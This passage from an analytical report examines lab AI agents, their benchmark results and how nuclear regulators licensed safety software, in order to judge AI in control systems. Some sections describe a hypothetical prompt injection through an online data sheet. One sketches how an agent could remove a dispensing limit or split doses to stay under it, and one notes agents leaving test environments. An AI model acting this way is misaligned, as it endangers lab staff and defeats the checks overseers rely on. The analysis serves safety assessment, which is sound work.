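Small numerical errors can get past a check too. In the RABIT test, the collaborator changed one height in a file of positions from 0.10 to 0.08. When the arm was empty, RABIT raised an alarm before the arm hit the platform. But when the arm was holding a vial, the vial hit the platform and broke before any alarm, because RABIT's rules did not account for the vial's length. The researchers then corrected the rules. The rules also depend on people entering the right numbers. While setting up RABIT, a Hein Lab researcher accidentally entered one position with the wrong sign.

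#### A misread sensor or image

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a system commands, those that actually occur and those its instruments measure. Suppose the agent on the flow-chemistry rig sets the heater to 140 °C. A partial blockage slows the liquid, which reaches 165 °C, but a sensor on a cooler stretch of tube still reads 140 °C. Because the reading matches the command, the agent carries on.

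Two of the planted mistakes worked this way. In one, the collaborator deleted the instruction to pick up a vial. The arm went through the rest of the experiment with nothing in its gripper, and RABIT raised no alarm because the gripper had no pressure sensor and there was no camera monitoring it. In another, one of the robot arms received an impossible position and skipped the move without raising an error. If that move was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle, the arm could go straight to the next position and hit the obstacle.

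#### Conflicting commands to shared equipment

Two agents that share equipment can cause an accident even if each has a sensible plan. One might open a furnace to load a sample while the other is heating the furnace.

In a physical version of this, a collaborator of Wattoo and colleagues sent one robot arm close to where another was already waiting, and the two collided without an alarm. The arms came from different manufacturers and used separate coordinate systems. When the researchers converted both to a common system, the calculated positions were wrong by 3 centimetres on average. In the end, they either let only one arm move at a time or gave each arm its own space.

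#### Hostile instructions hidden in data

An agent that reads web pages, manuals or data sheets may treat text inside them as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Coscientist, for example, relied on web pages and an equipment manual. In a hypothetical attack, someone adds a line to a solvent's online data sheet telling AI systems to dry the product at a much higher temperature, and the agent then sends a valid command to a real oven. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* also warns that attackers who broke into an autonomous laboratory could use it to make hazardous compounds.

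#### Pursuit of the task past a limit

An agent trying to raise a yield has a reason to get around a safety limit. The Hein Lab's 10-milligram check is part of the experiment script, so whoever writes the script can remove it. An agent that needed 30 milligrams could delete the check, or it could dispense 10 milligrams three times, keeping each command within the limit. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other systems, so a safety case cannot assume that an agent will stay within the software provided for it.

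#### How many of the mistakes RABIT caught

RABIT at first caught 8 of the collaborator's 16 mistakes. It caught 12 after the researchers changed its rules, and 13 with a simulator that checks the arm's path. It caught all six that could have broken expensive equipment, and raised no false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues caution that these rates may not hold in everyday use. One person invented all 16 mistakes, and the researchers improved the rules after seeing some of them.

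### LabSafety Bench

LabSafety Bench tests whether a model knows the hazards of laboratory work. Zhou and colleagues assembled 765 multiple-choice questions in line with American workplace safety rules, 133 of them with images. They also wrote 404 realistic scenarios and drew 3,128 open-ended tasks from them. These include listing the hazards in a scenario and predicting what would happen if something went wrong.

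The researchers tested 19 models. GPT-4o scored highest on the multiple-choice questions without images, with 86.55%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 84.49%. Listing hazards was harder, and the best score was 67.85%, from GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on predicting consequences, with 85.85%. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the scores are more useful for showing where models go wrong than for judging an agent today.

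Models scored an average of 70% for naming common hazards but only 53% for spotting ways that someone might operate the equipment improperly. Even the strongest models were weaker on radiation, physical hazards, electricity and equipment use, which matter a great deal in an accelerator or reactor building. On the multiple-choice questions, models most often went wrong by stressing one danger and giving too little weight to a more important one.

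GPT-4o mini won partly because it gave long answers. A model that lists more hazards is more likely to include the right ones, and when Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards per answer, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini. The researchers also let models look up reference documents to fill gaps in their knowledge, but their standard version of this often lowered scores.

### LABSHIELD

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) use a test that is closer to a robot's work in *LABSHIELD*. They recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. Each task has one of four safety levels. From lowest to highest, the robot may go ahead, should check or correct itself, should stop and alert someone, or should refuse.

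The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a separate, more open-ended test, they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan. Sun and colleagues combined ten measures from this test into a safety score. People with relevant training took both tests. The table gives percentage results for five of the 25 models with detailed scores.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Plans matching the experts' | High-risk tasks underestimated |
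|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 28.6 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of the 25 models, but it underestimated the risk in nearly half of the high-risk tasks, where the robot should have stopped or refused. Sun and colleagues credit models that reason step by step, including o3, with steadier judgements of risk, yet o3 underestimated high-risk tasks more often than GPT-4o, which does not reason step by step. The percentages are consistent with about 70 high-risk tasks, so the ten-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would be only about seven tasks.

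GPT-5.2 had the best safety score, partly because it named many hazards. It found 70% of the unsafe factors that the human experts had listed, but more than half of those it named were not on their list. A robot that stopped for every hazard the model named would halt constantly. The Berlinguette Lab's staff stopped using their sensors partly because of false alarms, and people could start to ignore an agent that raised too many.

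The models had particular trouble with clear glass. Maps of which parts of an image influenced a model's answer showed that opaque, high-contrast objects had a strong effect, while beakers and other transparent containers had little. Sharper images helped. Sun and colleagues also found that models did much worse when the prompt left out the explicit safety rules, so a score from a prompt that includes them may overstate how well an agent performs if it normally works without them.

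### Newer models on real laboratory evidence

The most recent scores come from *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October. Its 756 questions are drawn from real laboratory material such as photographs, instrument screens and chromatograms (charts that show what a mixture contains), and most concern organic synthesis. A question gives the background to an experiment and asks, for example, what state the experiment is in or what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.8%, GPT-5.5 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.9%.

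People also scored low on this test. On a subset of 100 questions, five participants with PhDs averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. Ten people are a small sample, and the test did not allow them to look again or take another measurement, as a chemist at the bench could. The models also had no tools. Still, the result weakens any argument based on low scores alone, because the person an agent replaces might not have scored higher.

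The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying than how many they made. Experts who examined the three leading models' answers found that they mainly misread the evidence, or reached conclusions or proposed actions that conflicted with it. Li and colleagues also replaced the images with ones that did not belong to the experiment. The average score across eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models do use the images, but they still earned about half their usual marks with the wrong ones. On real equipment, an agent whose camera pointed at the wrong vessel could still give advice that sounded reasonable.

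GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers, including their own. Experts who marked a sample of Claude Opus 4.7's answers gave them similar average scores, so the two models' marking seems reliable, at least for that model's answers.

### From test scores to real equipment

If a model fails to recognise an obvious hazard in a written question, an assessor has good reason to keep it away from that hazard. A high score is a much weaker reason to allow access, because the test usually ends when the model answers, while an agent has to act, observe the result and choose again. *Labference* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it checks whether a system chooses an appropriate next action after observing an outcome. One correct answer also does not show that the model would give it every time.

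People and programs that grade written plans can overrate them. In the LABSHIELD tests, GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6% for being workable and safe, but only 50% of those plans matched the ones experts had written. For the trained people's plans, the two figures were 88.4% and 85.4%. Some of GPT-5.2's mismatched plans may have been acceptable alternatives, but Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap in its figures to GPT-4o being a lenient judge that overlooked subtle safety violations. A laboratory that used one AI model to approve another's plans would face the same problem.

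*Safe-SDL* cites poor results on LabSafety Bench as evidence that laboratories need safeguards outside the model. They would need these safeguards even if the results were good, because a safety case must state how often the agent will place a demand on the protection system, and test scores do not measure that. An agent that underestimates 22.9% of dangerous situations, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would misjudge about 11 a year in a laboratory where 50 arise, but about one a year where five arise. Sun and colleagues chose their tasks to cover a wide range of dangers, so the mix does not show how often each one occurs on a particular rig. A laboratory could better estimate its demand rate by recording every command that its interlocks refuse, along with the agent's running hours and the work it was doing.

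## How did regulators come to accept software in reactor protection systems?

A reactor protection system drops the control rods and operates emergency pumps and valves when measurements such as temperature, pressure or neutron level cross a fixed limit. In the first nuclear power stations, relays and simple electronic circuits did this job. Around 1975, engineers in the United States, France and Canada began work on computers to replace them. Computers took up less space and could calculate limits that the circuits could only approximate.

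Regulators did not know how to judge these computers. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail from records of past failures, but software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in the requirements or the code, which may have no effect for years until a particular combination of readings exposes them. Testing also gives less assurance about software than about a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine and a half, but a program that works for readings of 9 and 10 may still fail at 9.5. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the final report of an official British study group, advised engineers to assume that even quite small programs contain design faults.

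### Darlington

In 1982 the electricity company Ontario Hydro chose computers to make the shutdown decisions at its new Darlington station near Toronto. Software had never had full control of such decisions at a Canadian nuclear plant. Each reactor has two shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The designers used different computers and programming languages for the two systems so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, counts 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal, a small amount of code by modern standards.

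The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised concerns in 1987, when the software was well advanced. The board had no experience of assessing a computerised safety system. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had tested the software thoroughly. But the requirements documents lacked detail, so nobody could check the code against a full statement of what it should do (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011, *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*).

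The board turned to David Parnas, a computer scientist, who proposed a way to make that check. Engineers wrote tables that described each shutdown system's behaviour with mathematical precision. A much simplified table might require a shutdown if the pressure is above its limit or if the sensor's signal is outside the range the sensor can produce, and no action otherwise. One team of analysts then worked through the code one subprogram at a time and drew up tables of its outputs for each set of inputs. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each mathematical difference would change what the system did. Finally, the companies took the board through the results at meetings chaired by an independent consultant.

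Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* reports that they also ran the software through about 10,000 randomly generated shutdown demands without a failure, and that the failure probability claimed for each system was about 1 in 10,000. The tests alone could not establish that figure, because a system with exactly that failure probability would still have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 demands without failing. Much of the argument therefore depended on the comparison of the code with the tables.

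The board granted a provisional licence in 1990, three years after it raised its concerns. The plant was ready to run before the analysis was complete, and the delay was extremely costly. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The board was satisfied that the software would work as written, but it thought even a small change might require repeating the whole analysis. It therefore told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain.

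For the redesign, the engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. They listed the changes that future engineers were likely to want and confined each one to a single module. The regulator could then examine less of the system, so once the work was complete, its staff picked one slice and reviewed it in detail. Since the developers could not predict which slice the staff would pick, a good result was also evidence about the rest of the software. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the whole certification effort lasted from 1989 to 2002.

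### Sizewell B

The British plan for Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast, also included two protection systems, but only one used computers. The computer-based primary system was to protect against every fault the designers had considered. The secondary system used hard-wired circuits and covered the more frequent faults. Both were at the design stage in June 1989, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1989). *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes each system as having four channels and acting when any two detected a problem. One faulty sensor could therefore neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

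This voting gave much less protection against software mistakes, because all four primary channels ran the same program and a fault in it could make all four fail on the same demand. The program had about 100,000 lines, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, believed no analysis could predict a numerical reliability for software of this kind. A minister's answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* confirms that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

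The inspectorate applied what it called a special case procedure, which it used when engineers could not demonstrate equipment's reliability by the usual means. Nuclear Electric had to support the safety case with several kinds of evidence, and its own independent assessment took about as much effort as the developer's work. Reviewers read the documents and the code. Analysts examined the finished program with a tool that checks code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this analysis. Other assessors checked that the instructions in the computers' memory chips matched the source code the reviewers had read. Engineers also connected the system to a test rig and fed it randomly chosen sequences of plant readings, with each test taking about five minutes. Welbourne cites a total of 250 person-years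 for the assessment, or one person-year for every 400 lines of code.

In 1991 the inspectorate said that software meeting every part of the procedure might support a failure probability as low as 1 in 10,000. Nuclear Electric needed only 1 in 1,000 from the computer-based system, which left some margin, and claimed 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired backup. Multiplying Nuclear Electric's two figures gives a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million. Sizewell B began generating electricity in 1995, about six years after its protection systems were at the design stage, though much of the assessment took place during construction.

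### Britain's two-part test

The approach at Sizewell B developed into the test that British inspectors use now. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) divides the evidence into production excellence (how well the developer made the system) and independent confidence-building (checks by people outside the supplier).

To show production excellence, the licensee needs evidence that the developer followed accepted standards for safety software, ran a proper quality management system and tested every function. Before installation, people who did not specify or design the system must check it against its specification. The on-site tests must be run by people who had no part in specifying, designing or making it. If the inspector finds a weakness, such as poor records of early code reviews, the licensee must do extra work to address it.

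Independent confidence-building normally starts when the developer has finished. A separate team examines the final version, preferably using different methods from the developer's. For the most important systems, ONR expects this team to analyse the source code in detail, so the supplier has to share it. The team also reviews the developer's tests and may run its own.

One option is statistical testing, in which testers choose demands at random, in the proportions that the plant would produce. According to ONR, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes per test, as at Sizewell B, that would take 160 days of continuous running. Every test must start with the system in the same state, and someone must be able to tell whether each response was right.

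Strong evidence in one part may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the licensee must correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is because faults that got past the developer suggest that its methods were poor and that the software may contain similar mistakes that the team missed.

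ONR also limits how low a failure probability a licensee can claim for a single computer-based system. The classes in the table range from systems that are a principal means of ensuring nuclear safety to those that play a minor part.

| Class | Claim that ONR initially expects to accept | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
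| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A licensee that needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 must normally add a second system built from simple hardware, as at Sizewell B. ONR may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, but it considers how to show that they fail independently an open question. Other countries have been more willing to rely on two computers. Both of Darlington's shutdown systems use software, and Welbourne describes French reactors in which a simpler computer system backs up the main one.

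### Why a second channel may add little

The argument over two computers is about common-cause failure, the problem of the crumbs on both of the deep fryer's sensors. A simple model called the beta factor shows how much it matters. If each of two channels fails on a fraction p of demands, independent failures would coincide on p² of them. The model adds a term for shared causes:

P ≈ p² + βp

Here P is the probability that both channels fail, and β is the fraction of one channel's failures that also disable the other. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the independent term is 0.000001 and the shared term is 0.0001. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, while an engineer who assumed independence would expect one failure in a million. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from shared faults.

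| Share of failures in common (β) | How often both channels fail, if each fails once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in about 91,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in about 10,000 |
| 1 | Once in about 1,000 |

When β is 1, the second channel adds no protection. Two channels that run the same program have a β close to 1 for software faults, so Sizewell B's four identical channels could not support a stronger claim about the software. The extra channels still help if a circuit in one of them burns out.

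Having another team write a different program lowers β, but probably not to zero. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Partly because of that experiment, Littlewood and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that diverse software is little more than ten times as reliable as a single version, which corresponds to a β of about 0.1 in the formula.

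The two systems can share faults because both teams work from the same requirements. If the requirements contain the wrong pressure limit, both programs will enforce it, however well they are written. Welbourne mentions informal reports that, in finished high-integrity systems, about as many defects come from the requirements as from mistakes in implementing them. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the two systems measure different things or act in different ways, as with the rods and the liquid at Darlington.

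Even Sizewell B's figure depends on how often the computers and the backup would fail together. It assumes that the computers would fail only 1 time in 1,000 on the 1 in 10,000 demands when the backup fails. If they failed 1 time in 100 on those demands, the combined probability of failure would be one in a million, ten times the claimed figure. ONR says the lower figure was accepted because the backup is simple. An engineer can examine a simple circuit completely, and it is unlikely to contain the kind of mistake that programmers make.

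### American policy and Oconee

The NRC has concentrated on what would happen if the software failed, and has not set a numerical limit like Britain's. In 1991 its staff set out their concerns about digital systems in new reactors. In 1993 the agency's commissioners replied to a staff policy proposal, SECY-93-087, with a memorandum establishing a four-point policy that still shapes American practice.

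An applicant had to assess whether the plant had enough defence in depth and diversity. For each accident in its safety analysis, it had to work out what would happen if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system, using realistic assumptions about the plant. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function, or a different function that gave adequate protection. Operators also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the same computers. According to a later NRC account of the policy, the staff had wanted these controls to be hard-wired, but the commissioners found that wording "highly prescriptive" and left the details to case-by-case judgement.

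The first replacement of an American reactor protection system under this policy was at Oconee, a three-reactor station in South Carolina. Its owner, Duke Energy, applied in January 2008 to replace analogue electronics from the 1970s with Teleperm XS, a digital system from the French company Areva. The application, *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade* (Baxter, 2008), covered both the system that shuts down the reactor and the one that starts emergency equipment. The NRC wanted to be sure that the new equipment would respond safely in both normal conditions and emergencies.

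Duke supplied 142 sets of documents between its 2008 application and the approval in January 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station* (Ray, 2011) reports that Duke also tested the design requirements and operating modes at the site, and that NRC inspectors examined that testing. The formal review took two years. Taipower, Taiwan's electricity company, studied the project before planning its own upgrades and put the licensing process at more than five years, which must include work before the application. The American Nuclear Society reports that Duke, Areva and the NRC had many prolonged discussions, and that Duke had made the process harder by adopting new fire-protection standards at the same time. Duke finished upgrading the first reactor in 2011 and scheduled the other two for 2012 and 2013.

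### PUR-1

Purdue University's small research reactor, PUR-1, was a much easier case. In 2012 Purdue won a government grant to replace the reactor's vacuum tubes and hand-soldered wiring, which dated from the 1960s. In 2019 the NRC licensed what Purdue called the country's first entirely digital reactor instrumentation and control system. The project took seven years, including the time to design and build the equipment as well as the review.

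The NRC had historically accepted only parts certified under American standards, which Purdue said were too expensive for a university. Some of Purdue's parts had German nuclear certification instead. Energy Central's *Tiny but Mighty, This Reactor's Controls Are Entirely Digital* reports that the NRC accepted them under a policy of matching its requirements to risk and performance. Clive Townsend, the reactor's supervisor, took this as a sign that the agency was moving towards approval for large reactors.

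PUR-1 is limited to 12 kilowatts, and a failure that would be minor there could be a serious accident at a power station, so the approval is a poor guide to how much evidence a large reactor would need. In addition, the 2019 licence was for conventional digital equipment, not the reinforcement-learning model that researchers later tried to connect to the reactor's auxiliary rod.

### The 2023 decision and Limerick

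American power companies had long wanted more freedom from the 1993 policy, and they asked the NRC to let them use risk calculations to show that they did not need a separate backup system. The NRC staff instead reaffirmed the policy in 2009, in SECY-09-0061. Critics argued that the concerns behind it no longer applied, because modern methods of analysis could deal with common-cause failure and other industries already used them for critical software. The staff reaffirmed the policy again in 2018 but added guiding principles that made it easier to apply. Those principles went into the January 2021 version of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance NRC reviewers use to assess common-cause failure in digital systems.

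In August 2022 the NRC staff changed their position and asked the commissioners to allow risk-informed arguments, including arguments for having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, SECY-22-0076). The commissioners approved the request with edits on 25 May 2023 (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*). Applicants must still analyse each common-cause failure that reviewers ask them to assume, but they may use realistic accident analysis, a risk-informed approach or both.

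The new route is most convincing for rare faults. If a fault would require the digital system only once in 100,000 years, an applicant could assume that the software always fails and still argue that the risk is too small to justify a backup. For a fault that occurs every year, the same assumption would give an accident every year, so the applicant would need either a backup or a believable probability of software failure. The British study group's 1998 doubts about such probabilities still apply.

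The NRC commissioners gave the staff a year to finish the guidance, and Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 followed in 2024. It keeps the older route alongside the new one. During the revision, the staff declined a request to limit the guidance to safety-related systems. An agent that only controlled a plant in normal operation would probably not be safety-related, but its developer still could not assume that the guidance was irrelevant.

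The largest American approval so far is for the Limerick power station in Pennsylvania, which has two boiling-water reactors. Its owner, Constellation, applied in September 2022, eight months before the commissioners' decision of May 2023, and the NRC (2026) announced its approval on 5 January 2026. Limerick is the first operating American plant allowed to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. This makes common-cause failure more important, because one software fault could now affect several safety functions.

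Constellation (2026) puts the project's cost at $167 million. The approval allows installation but does not mean the new system is already protecting the reactors. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* reports that Constellation will install it in phases and fit the digital control rooms while the reactors are shut down for refuelling. Limerick is therefore a precedent for licensing but does not yet provide a record of reliable operation.

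### What carries over to AI

In all five cases, the regulator approved fixed code that people could inspect and check against written requirements. A developer can also keep an AI model fixed, by stopping its training and using the same version, but the model is much harder to inspect. Analysts could not draw up either of Darlington's two sets of tables for a language model, because it has no full specification and nobody can work out from its internal numbers what it will do for every input.

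ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an advisory report for the regulator, concludes that British safety principles are sound enough to cover AI but that the supporting guidance needs more interpretation. Production excellence, for example, would have to include the choice of training data, and the report recommends new guidance on that choice. Code analysis would still be useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that passes its commands to a pump, but it would reveal little about why the model chose a command.

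Statistical testing looks more promising, since testers can count a system's failures without understanding how it works. But ONR accepts it only for systems that respond to separate demands, not for those that operate continuously. Each test must also start from an identical state. An agent that remembers yesterday's experiments is in a different state today, and its own choices affect which situations it meets next. According to the 2021 report, even thorough testing of a machine-learning system can miss defects that lie between the test cases.

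The beta-factor problem applies when a second AI model checks the first. Suppose that a model approves a dangerous plan once in 100 demands, and that a second copy makes 90% of the same mistakes. The formula gives 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0091, or one failure in about 110 demands, which is barely better than one model alone. The 90% is only an illustration, but two copies have the same training and are likely to share nearly all their faults. Different instructions, or the randomness in a model's answers, might make their mistakes differ a little.

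A model from another company should do better, though nobody knows by how much. Companies often train their models on similar material, and the models can share weaknesses. The models in the LABSHIELD laboratory tests had particular trouble with clear glass, so a second model might well miss the same beaker as the first. If experts cannot yet show that two conventional programs fail independently, an applicant with two language models should not multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

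The board's first licence for Darlington prohibited any change to the shutdown software, because nobody could be sure what else a change would affect. Ontario Hydro solved this by confining likely changes to separate modules. Further training can alter an AI model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, and a model has no equivalent modules to confine the effects, so a new version would need much of the original evidence again.

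Regulators needed more than familiarity to overcome their early doubts about protection software. At Darlington and Sizewell B, engineers spent years producing evidence about the code itself, and British regulators still limit what an operator can claim. To overcome similar doubts about AI, developers would need new evidence of comparable strength, because much of the old kind does not apply. An AI agent might still be more reliable than anyone can show beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some aircraft software had run for years without a failure, although nobody could have demonstrated such high reliability when it entered service.

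A more direct lesson is to keep control separate from protection. Wassyng and colleagues say Darlington's safety guarantees were possible because the Canadian regulator insisted on this separation, which kept the shutdown software simple enough to check. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, apply the idea to an imaginary robot that uses AI to survey a pond of spent nuclear fuel. They judge that engineers cannot yet claim any particular reliability for its machine-learning parts, so they surround the robot with whiskers connected to switches, which cut the power to its propellers when it touches something. The argument about collisions therefore depends on the switches rather than on how well the AI steers.

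They still need a modest claim for the robot's steering, because constant collisions would wear out the switches or tempt the operator to disable them. Even a modest claim can call for the two-part test, which ONR advises inspectors to consider applying to a computer-based control system if the safety case relies on fewer than 0.3 dangerous failures a year, or about one every three years. A nuclear operator that wanted to put an AI agent in control could avoid relying on such a figure by assuming the agent fails more often and building a protection system that can cope with the extra demands.

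## What do nuclear regulators now say about AI?

The British and American nuclear regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. A British nuclear site that uses AI still needs an adequate safety case and must still reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An American applicant must meet the same licensing requirements as for any other equipment. Most of what the regulators have published about AI itself is non-binding and consists of principles, trial exercises and commissioned research. These publications help an applicant predict a regulator's questions but don't commit the regulator to accepting the applicant's answers.

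### The 2024 principles paper

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint paper on principles for AI in nuclear facilities. They state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure could affect safety or security, and by how much the AI does without a person. The second measure is based partly on the NRC's autonomy scale. The examples in the table's bottom row come from the regulators, and those in the top row are illustrations.

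| | AI advises and a person decides | AI acts, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: searching old training manuals | Region 2: running the heating in an office block |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain a safety system | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection |

The main difference between regions 3 and 4 is the time available to check the AI's output. A mistake in the design of a safety system could be very serious, but engineers may have weeks to find it before anyone builds the system. In region 4, a person may not be able to check the output within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

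This grid includes the consequences of failure, which the NRC's autonomy scale leaves out. A learned model that moved the auxiliary rod in Purdue's PUR-1 reactor would be in region 2 or region 4, depending on how much reactivity the rod could add. But the regulators give no numerical boundary between the rows, and they say the grid is not a way to quantify risk.

Region 4 is difficult because, according to the regulators, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also believe that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. A British licensee normally has to support a figure such as 1 failure in 1,000 demands for a computer-based safety system. If part of that system were a learned model, the licensee would have no accepted way to calculate how much the model adds to the failure probability.

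The regulators therefore suggest relying on conventional devices around the AI, which can restrict what goes into and comes out of a model. If every output the devices allow is safe, an unexpected output matters much less. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, which may not be AI. They think AI would be very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences that no conventional device could prevent.

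AI can also be the safer choice. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its walls. An AI-controlled machine doing this work might damage the cabinet, but the workers would receive less radiation. The regulators accept that the benefit could outweigh the risk and advise designers to plan how the system would recover from a failure.

The regulators do not expect AI-specific nuclear standards in the near future. In the meantime, they suggest that an operator identify the existing standards that apply, find where AI does not fit them, and add a safeguard for each gap. For an AI system that advises control-room staff, the applicable standards would include those for control rooms and safety software. In Canada, they could also include REGDOC-2.5.2, the regulator's document on reactor design.

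### The American review of existing rules

In June 2023, the NRC began checking its rules against possible uses of AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods NRC staff accept for meeting the regulations. The NRC describes the current framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification or further guidance.

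Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the contractor, Southwest Research Institute, found possible gaps in 71 of the guides. Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, lists eight categories:

- actions that a guide assumes a person will perform
- special computations
- testing before and during start-up that may omit AI
- living and working conditions in a plant that operates autonomously
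- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- training and human factors, along with other miscellaneous matters

Suppose a guide assumes that an operator will check a valve's position every shift. If an AI system takes over the check, the guide doesn't explain how the applicant can show that the system does it well enough.

The existing rules are "generally sufficient" in the sense that they can cover AI, but an applicant may still be unable to satisfy them. A rule that requires reliable protection applies to a learned model as written, but the applicant has to demonstrate that reliability, and the NRC has said that no method exists to quantify it.

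The NRC has become less interested in writing new rules. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (February 2025) reported that the agency was looking at more concise requirements, although Dennis considered the existing regulations fairly flexible. By September, a working group had put new rulemaking among its least preferred options, along with making no change, revising the guides one by one and relying on professional bodies' standards. It preferred new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

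Later work has concentrated on condition monitoring, which uses live data to detect equipment that is starting to fail. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a way for the NRC to decide how closely to examine a monitoring system. Reviewers would consider how important the equipment is to safety, the system's function (describing, diagnosing or predicting faults), what the system's failure could cause, and how well proven the technology is. None of these functions includes acting on a prediction, so the approach would need another category for an agent that does. In May 2026 the NRC was still developing a framework for evaluating machine learning in this field.

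The 2024 principles warn that attackers could alter an AI system's behaviour, for example through the data used to train it. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reports that in May the NRC sought a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI in reactors and find gaps in its guidance. For an agent that reads outside documents, the risks would include hostile instructions hidden in the text.

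The NRC has a separate AI strategy for its own office work. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* describes uses such as reviewing licence applications and preparing inspections, which set no precedent for AI in a plant. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

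#### A practice application

The NRC has also done a trial review of a mock application. Argonne National Laboratory wrote the application, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise.

The application was for software that monitors a sodium purification system at Argonne. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant, and a component called a cold trap removes impurities from it. The software compares sensor readings with a physics model of the healthy system. It treats any mismatch as a symptom, then ranks the likely causes using the symptoms and estimates of how common each fault is.

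The ranking depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose only a bad sensor or a blocked trap could explain a high temperature reading. Suppose also that bad sensors are four times as common as blocked traps, but a blocked trap is ten times as likely to produce that reading. The odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of a blockage, or a probability of 71%. If bad sensors were 20 times as common, the probability of a blockage would fall to 33%. The reviewers asked Argonne how a plant should set these starting probabilities.

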